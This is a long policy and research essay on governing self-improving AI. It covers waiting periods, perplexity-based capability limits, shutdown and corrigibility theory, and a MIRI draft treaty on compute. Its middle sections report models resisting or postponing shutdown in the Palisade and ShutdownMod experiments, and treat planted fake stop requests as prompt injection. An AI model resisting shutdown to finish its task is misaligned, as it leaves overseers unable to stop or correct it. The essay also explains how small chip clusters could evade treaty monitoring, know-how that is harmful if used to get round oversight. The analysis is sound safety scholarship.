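When the wait ends, the model may start work regardless of what the investigators have found, unless the agency extends the wait or blocks the model. Amodei's proposal would therefore be weak without his fifth principle. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes one version of that principle, a checkpoint at which a sufficiently capable model needs evidence of specific safety properties before it can advance or go into use. OpenAI's proposal has the same central idea.

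### How far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, write that they consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) sets out the two principles they propose for shared standards:

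- Developers should accept limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can change as confidence in safety and alignment techniques grows.
- Developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

The principle about people is more unusual because OpenAI would apply it even if researchers solved alignment. OpenAI argues that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding. Conitzer's third level, at which people cannot follow the AI's concepts, is a good example of this. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added in a post accompanying the essay that the limits could also rise as human capabilities grow.

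The two companies' proposals would work better together. A waiting period alone would delay increases in AI's capabilities without capping them. If there were only a limit, a developer could reach it within weeks, before anyone had developed the safeguards needed to go further.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for its thresholds is perplexity, used together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, then over N tokens

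log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower scores mean better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued for using this as a shared measure and released OpenAI's own scores. The scores come from a fixed sample of the company's code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The table also gives the typical probability of the right token, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

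| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities expected, but OpenAI does not know which |

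Pachocki favours perplexity because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of data. To predict the next line of a program well, for instance, a model needs some grasp of what the program is for. He thinks later methods mainly bring that intelligence out. He also argues that perplexity works equally well whether people or AI systems made the improvement. This is useful for RSI because he expects AI-driven research to produce a rush of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring can improve.

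A limit on the score also has an advantage over limits on computing power, which developers can get round by finding more efficient methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a METR employee made this point in a personal capacity. A developer can also follow the score during pretraining, so it could stop at a limit rather than discover afterwards that it had gone past.

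Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out.

Companies train on different data, use different tests, and split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so that the total in the formula above is 800 for both before dividing by N. If one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their models score 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix the difference in tokens, but not the differences in training data.

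Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The greater problem for a safety limit is that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so OpenAI could propose stopping at 0.70 without being able to say what danger begins there. A score of 0.70 also doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI's main principle is about.

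The third weakness is that perplexity does not measure progress after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed every improvement between the two. A developer that reached a perplexity limit could move its chips to reinforcement learning and continue the self-improvement loop. Any serious limit would need a separate measure of progress after pretraining, and OpenAI has not proposed a specific one.

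Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows what it is. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. As Pachocki says, smaller gains near the floor would mean larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large leaps.

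OpenAI admits that the sample behind its published data is small. thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but cannot rule out. Perplexity still looks worth publishing as an early warning, but it is much less suitable as the sole test of whether a company may continue.

### Who would measure and enforce the limits?

Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company exceeded it. OpenAI currently tests its models on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. A limit would also give companies near it a reason to want a worse score, which they could get by leaving some code out of the training data. An independent body with a varied, secret set of test texts would make this harder, and embedded evaluators could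 run the test.

Enforcement would need a law or a binding agreement. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei suggested in September that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Punto Informatico considers a law more likely under the new Congress, where Democrats have a majority, but points out that President Trump could veto it.

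The hardest case is a threshold for which nobody can find adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This problem could arise at the first threshold, where OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can still monitor the models. Its own evidence shows that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Pachocki expects the current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. He wants developers to wait for a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, but nobody knows whether researchers can build such a successor.

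A company stuck at a threshold for two years would be under great pressure to decide that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic relaxed its promise to pause after concluding that some of its requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Altman's wording makes it easier to decide that safeguards are good enough, because limits that rise with "confidence in safety measures" can rise when people become more confident for bad reasons. It would be safer to set the test in advance. Developers would still have to justify the pass mark, but they could agree, for example, that monitors must catch 99 per cent of sabotage attempts by a model told to hide them, that outsiders will run the test, and that failure means no further progress.

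### Objections and replies

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a fair description of what OpenAI published, which contains no number, date or penalty, though a limit that changes with the evidence can still be a real limit. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Business Standard finds a similar gap in both companies' plans, since there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor.

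Häggström argues that Amodei's plan is far too weak. Even if AI needs six more generations to get beyond human control, and all progress stops during each wait, Anthropic's rule gains only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He also objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them unless competitors do. Amodei's response to calls for a stop in general is that it would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. These are reasons for caution about long unilateral pauses, but they don't explain why Anthropic can't wait longer than 14 days, when it has just put off pretraining for six weeks.

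Others think the proposals go too far. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air claims that Amodei's plan would hand control of American AI to evaluators and other institutions with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

The worry about capture is more convincing for some of the five principles than for others. Risk assessments and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but the waiting period mostly burdens the leading companies, because a newcomer whose model is behind the frontier would not have to wait. The evaluator METR has publicly called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own warning thresholds, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Still, a company should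 not choose or pay its own inspectors. A law could have the government license them and fund them through a levy on the whole industry.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection. With 120-day generations, a 90-day wait would cut the pace of American companies to 57 per cent of its previous level if research stopped completely during the wait. A Chinese competitor that kept going at the old pace would close a six-month gap in about 14 months. If both sides could produce a generation in 30 days, it would close the gap in only eight months. The wait slows a fast loop more, which makes it more effective but also helps a competitor that ignores it catch up sooner. These figures are worst cases, because research would continue with older models and a follower may slow down once it has nobody left to copy. Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips, so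 that the American lead is large enough to allow for the delay.

Le Pogam also says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. An agency that could extend a waiting period indefinitely could favour one company over another or use its power for political ends. Amodei does propose a defined administrative process for blocking a model. Lawmakers could require the agency to publish its reasons, allow appeals to the courts and set an expiry date for each extension, although a dangerous model might stay in use during a lengthy appeal. An order to stop using a model would also achieve little if nobody could reliably switch the model off.

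## Switching off a single AI system

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recall in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). This still works for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can end the program without the model's cooperation.

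A system off-switch is the ability to stop a particular AI system and keep it stopped. For a system with many copies and wide access, that requires more than a power button:

1. Somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. They know which systems are involved.
3. They can reach every copy.
4. They are willing to bear the cost of stopping.
5. The system does not resist.

A shutdown can fail for most of these reasons even if the AI never resists. The incidents of 2026 showed that people may learn of a problem months late or not know whose agents are responsible. The developer also cannot shut down copies that other people run from published or stolen weights.

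The harm done by switching off an AI system depends on who relies on it. Stopping the OpenAI test that set off an alert in June would have done little more than delay a result. A hospital that used a model to monitor its patients would have far more to lose. An AI company might also use a model to monitor its other agents, so switching it off would remove a safeguard along with the danger.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models to have the means for a prompt "full shutdown" in place before training began. This meant stopping the training as well as every copy and modified version under the developer's control. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down any resources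 a customer was using to train an advanced model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The shutdown clause dealt mainly with reaching every copy of a model. It would have been useful because a developer must keep track of all the copies to be able to stop them. But the ability to shut a model down doesn't determine when a company must do so, and no law can guarantee that the model won't resist shutdown.

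### Why an AI might resist

An AI could resist shutdown without fearing death, because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, and there is a one in five chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 80 to 100 per cent. MIRI argues more generally that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach without interference.

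Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to show mathematically that an AI is likely to resist being shut down. They assume that training determines an AI's behaviour only in the situations it covers, and that all goals consistent with that training are equally likely. If, in a new situation, there are nine other states in which the AI could remain indefinitely, and it cares enough about the distant future, the chance that shutdown is its best option is at most about one in ten.

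In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that training carries over to new situations much better than this. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never come across one before. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even if we know what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values, we know little about what it will do with the values it has.

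These objections are convincing against using the theorems to predict how an AI will behave. But the theorems still show that having goals does not by itself make an AI accept shutdown, so developers have to create that acceptance through training or design.

### How much should shutdown be worth?

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2026) presents it as a more neutral target than the full set of human values. Developers who disagree about what an AI should do can still agree that they want to be able to stop it.

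Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent's goals to meet five requirements:

- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

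The obvious approach is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but it is difficult to choose how many. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses the button. The agent can manipulate people to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9 points. The table shows the agent's expected points for each choice.

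| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by preventing shutdown if shutdown is worth nothing, and by causing it if shutdown is worth 20 points. A penalty for shutdown would give the agent even more reason to prevent it. In this example, the agent gains nothing by manipulation when shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. The range narrows as fewer points are deducted for manipulation, and if none are deducted, only a value of exactly 10 removes the incentive to manipulate.

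*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that wants to shut down and can do so itself is fairly safe but not very useful. Soares and colleagues are more worried about an agent that wants to shut down but needs a person to switch it off, because it might deliberately do harm to make people do so.

A fixed number of points would also soon be wrong, because the value of the agent's work changes as it goes along. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a bonus that adjusts itself, based on an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. After a press, the agent receives the value of shutting down plus

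bonus = E[value of normal work | no press] − E[value of shutting down | press]

where E stands for the expected value. The two cases are now always worth the same in expectation, so the agent will not give up any of its work to change the chance of a press.

But the bonus gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose its work is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. If it first builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of its work without a press becomes 10. The bonus raises the value of shutting down to 10 as well, so the agent gets 10 points however the coin lands.

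Soares and colleagues do not think developers can solve this by adding penalties for deception or for tampering with the button. The agent would still have a reason to search for a kind of deception that the penalties did not cover, and the researchers consider it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail.

It is also hard to define shutdown exactly. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the cranes instantly could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything safely could take days, and part of the AI would have to keep running until it was done. *Human Control* (2023) deals with part of this problem by treating an AI as off only if any agents under it are off too, and by separating the AI's decision to obey from whether it has actually stopped.

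### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley described the difficulty more generally in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He proved three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop the shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thorstad explains that, according to one theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button isn't pressed to what it expects if it is will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The conditions include that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button.

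Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of action of the same length. In a five-move game, it prefers two coins to one. But it has no preference between a two-move game and a five-move game, however many coins the longer one offers. This lack of preference is more robust than the exact balance Soares and colleagues were looking for, which one extra coin would upset.

Thornley and several colleagues trained agents this way in simple grid games, in which an agent could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for choosing unpredictably between the possible lengths. The measure of unpredictability was

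−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while one that chooses the same length nine times out of ten scores only 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

Thorstad's main complaint is that Thornley's agent performs worse than an ordinary one. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100. An ordinary agent will extend the game and collect 100, while Thornley's will extend it half the time and collect 50.5 on average. This is a real loss, but it comes from not letting the agent decide how long to run. In AI research the developer should probably make that decision anyway, so the loss may be acceptable. A bigger doubt is whether the training would still work in a very capable agent, which could affect how long it runs in many ways that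 nobody thought to include in the training.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem leaves out the moment when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when somebody asks, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful.

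### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modeled the second possibility, that a request is evidence, as a simple game. A robot is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without permission, switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

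Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −20. Acting without permission is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, the person will approve the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

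Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43, so an unsure robot has a reason to wait even for a fairly unreliable person.

Now suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good. Acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot prefers to act without permission when e exceeds about 0.095. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

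| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

The robot waits for the person's answer because it is unsure what the person wants and trusts the person to know better. If it were sure, it would gain nothing by waiting, and even a small chance of human error would be a reason to go ahead. If it didn't trust the person's judgement, it would learn too little from the answer to make waiting worthwhile.

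Sometimes we would want the robot to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a very capable AI might come to see all of us as no more fit than a toddler to switch it off, whether or not it was right.

Developers cannot avoid this just by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated doubt makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also acknowledge that the robot learns about the plan only from the person's decision. If it could learn about the person another way, it might do better by disabling the switch first, learning what it needs and then deciding for itself.

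Later work has questioned other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot would do under any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the particular patterns in the original paper as typically unrealistic. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not defer because it might not value learning, or because it might not be certain that the person's response would reveal what people actually want.

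Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper problem a year before the game. An AI with the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction may be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Uncertainty makes an AI correctable only about the questions it considers open. It will not help developers fix a mistake in how the AI is supposed to answer those questions.

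*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and uses both uncertainty and gaps in preference like those in Thornley's agents. Combining the two ideas may work better than using either alone. But developers do not yet know how to check that a large language model has the preferences any of these theories require, so they have to rely on experiments.

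### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that requesting another problem would trigger their shutdown. It counted a model as resisting shutdown if the model still managed to answer more problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

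Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when Palisade told it to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and concluded that the model resisted shutdown because it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that it also disappeared in three leading models when they were told in the prompt that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable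 system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after being told this.

One commenter on DeepMind's post thought "ambiguity" was the wrong word. In this commenter's view, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with their goals, but did not consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. Another commenter distinguished between avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task and avoiding it because survival helps with almost any goal. The experiment supports the narrower explanation, that the models avoided shutdown to finish their task. This is still an example of the coffee problem, in which a robot blocks its off-switch so that it can finish an errand.

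Thorstad has four reasons for not drawing conclusions about catastrophe from Palisade's study:

- The task was harmless.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Under explicit instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one model.
- Clearer instructions could remove the resistance.

These are good reasons not to predict that future AI will resist shutdown in an emergency. But a developer who wants to rely on an off-switch needs evidence that the system won't resist, and a test in which compliance depended on the exact wording is only weak evidence of that.

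### Do newer models stop when asked?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on 2026 models. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks for coding and computer tasks, and SWE-chat contains real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tried six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

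Palisade's critics had blamed unclear instructions. A related problem is that an agent may not know whom to obey. An agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a task may reasonably suspect a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has hidden in the data. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried the operator's digital signature.

Under these conditions, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. No model complied every time. Without the tool, most models did much worse. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results, including those from a separate test in which the researchers planted a fake request in a file or query result.

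| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

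Fable 5 failed to stop for nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests, but this is less serious given that it ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the fake ones. An off-switch that anybody can press is a weakness too, because an attacker could use it to turn off a monitor or a defensive system. The signature check is an easy improvement that developers could adopt now.

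Letting the model check the signature does not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Some of this may be confusion, since in nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In other cases, the model's stated reason was that the task came first or was almost finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that told it to stop immediately as a reason to hurry and finish. Another AI model sorted these explanations into categories, and they may not be the real causes of the behaviour.

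Even the lowest rates of ignoring requests to stop would matter in a large group of agents. If each of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring such a request, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one carried on. A developer therefore also needs a way to stop agents by force, which is harder once they have administrator access to its systems, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

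The models may also behave worse in real use than they did in the tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge the transcripts. Both easily recognised the benchmark tests as evaluations, but they found the tests built from real conversations about as natural as ordinary use. The experiment also starts only when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to make the request would count as fully compliant. Finally, the models were pursuing only the goals they were given in the tests, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

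### When the system builds its successor

Self-improvement makes the requirement about other agents the most important of the five that Soares and colleagues set out. Their self-adjusting bonus fails it completely. Suppose an agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take one extra minute. The agent will not spend that minute, however much damage the machinery would do after someone pressed the button. The bonus always makes a shutdown worth as much to the agent as normal work, so the agent gains by saving the minute and loses nothing if the shutdown is disastrous.

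The result shows that an agent could obey its own shutdown button perfectly and still have no reason to give its successor one. It does not predict what today's models will do, because they do not maximise a formula of this kind. The experiments so far do not settle whether real models would give a successor a shutdown button. Palisade and Biyani et al. tested only how models responded to their own shutdown.

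Good behaviour can fail to carry over even when people are in charge, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The off-switch game suggests another reason for concern. A more capable successor may be more confident in its plans, and people may make more mistakes judging plans they barely understand. In the earlier example, raising the robot's confidence from 95 to 99 per cent lowers the human error rate it will tolerate from 9.5 to 2 per cent.

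A developer could reduce the risk by testing how every new model responds to a shutdown request before letting it do any research. This is worth doing, but the developer has to repeat it for every generation, and the tests must also reveal whether a model would try to stop people from making the request. If the previous generation helps design the tests, people need a reason to trust that generation too.

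A successful shutdown also leaves most of the self-improvement loop intact. The developer still has the training code, the data, the chips and the older models that helped to build the one it switched off. If the developer can build a new generation in 30 days, it could soon have a replacement, with the same fault unless someone has found the cause. Other companies may be close to building something similar, and their work would continue. Keeping a dangerous kind of AI switched off would therefore require stopping the research that leads to it everywhere that people or machines can do it.

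## Stopping the whole industry by international agreement

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would stop frontier AI development in every country, possibly for decades. Six months before the draft, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher, compared the alternatives. It defines an industry off-switch as the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop frontier AI development across companies and countries, and a halt as the use of that ability. A government could therefore help build the off-switch while hoping never to need a halt.

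Barnett and Scher want both an off-switch and a halt, but they think the off-switch should be uncontroversial even among people who oppose a halt. That is a little optimistic, because governments would have to learn where the world's AI chips are and what people use them for in order to build it. Companies and armies may object to that even if nobody ever orders a halt.

Waiting for an emergency would be risky, though, because MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days just to find and register their chips. If progress were ten times as fast as now, as in the projection by Chan and colleagues, developers would make as much progress in those 120 days as they now make in more than three years.

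### Four courses

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each. One of these risks is "lock-in", in which a harmful regime or harmful values become permanent.

| Course | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch and halt | Countries build the ability to stop frontier AI and eventually use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
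| US national project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries slow each other down by threatening to attack AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A US national project would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid a war with them, keep its AI under control and stop the people in charge from seizing power. Failing at any one of these could be disastrous. Light regulation is close to what exists now. Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. They also expect companies to release the weights of very capable models, which could help someone make a biological weapon long before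 anyone has a defence.

These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and someone who thinks alignment is easier would change several of them. The low rating for the risk of war under a halt looks particularly generous. The risk may be low while everyone complies, but MIRI's treaty would allow airstrikes on data centres if someone didn't. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy", since people would still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely.

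### The limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and each member would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an urgent case, its head could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, but the Council would have to agree to keep them tighter for longer.

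The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, known as FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may go ahead without telling the coalition |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
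| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would cover training that uses more than 10^24 operations, which is a low threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. People could keep using those models but could not make large changes to them. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty comes into force.

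Small groups of chips would escape monitoring altogether. The draft allows up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16. To reach the limit for a new model they would need

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

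or about two years. The same chips would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 in a week, and the limit of 10^23 for further training in about ten weeks. Keeping an illegal training run secret for two years would be difficult, but ten weeks is much more manageable, so a small cheat would probably do better to improve an existing model than to train a new one.

A richer cheat could buy ten such clusters for about $5 million and, if the clusters worked together perfectly, reach 10^24 in ten weeks. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a site or a fast connection, or if they work on the same job. Inspectors would still have to discover that separate sites were running the same job.

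### Finding and watching the chips

Each country would move all larger clusters into declared facilities within 120 days and give the technical body a register of every chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies could keep their data centres, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

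New chips should be easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine critical to producing them. The coalition would track each chip from the factory to a declared facility.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

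The difficulty is finding undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and say finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The draft's limit is therefore well below the size they are confident anyone could detect. To find small clusters, the draft relies on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, to whom countries would offer protection and asylum.

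### Why a fixed limit wears away

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need 1/27 of the original amount after three years. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would then take about 3.7 × 10^22, and the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 27 days instead of two years. After a little more than four years it would take less than 10^22, so the developer would not have to report it.

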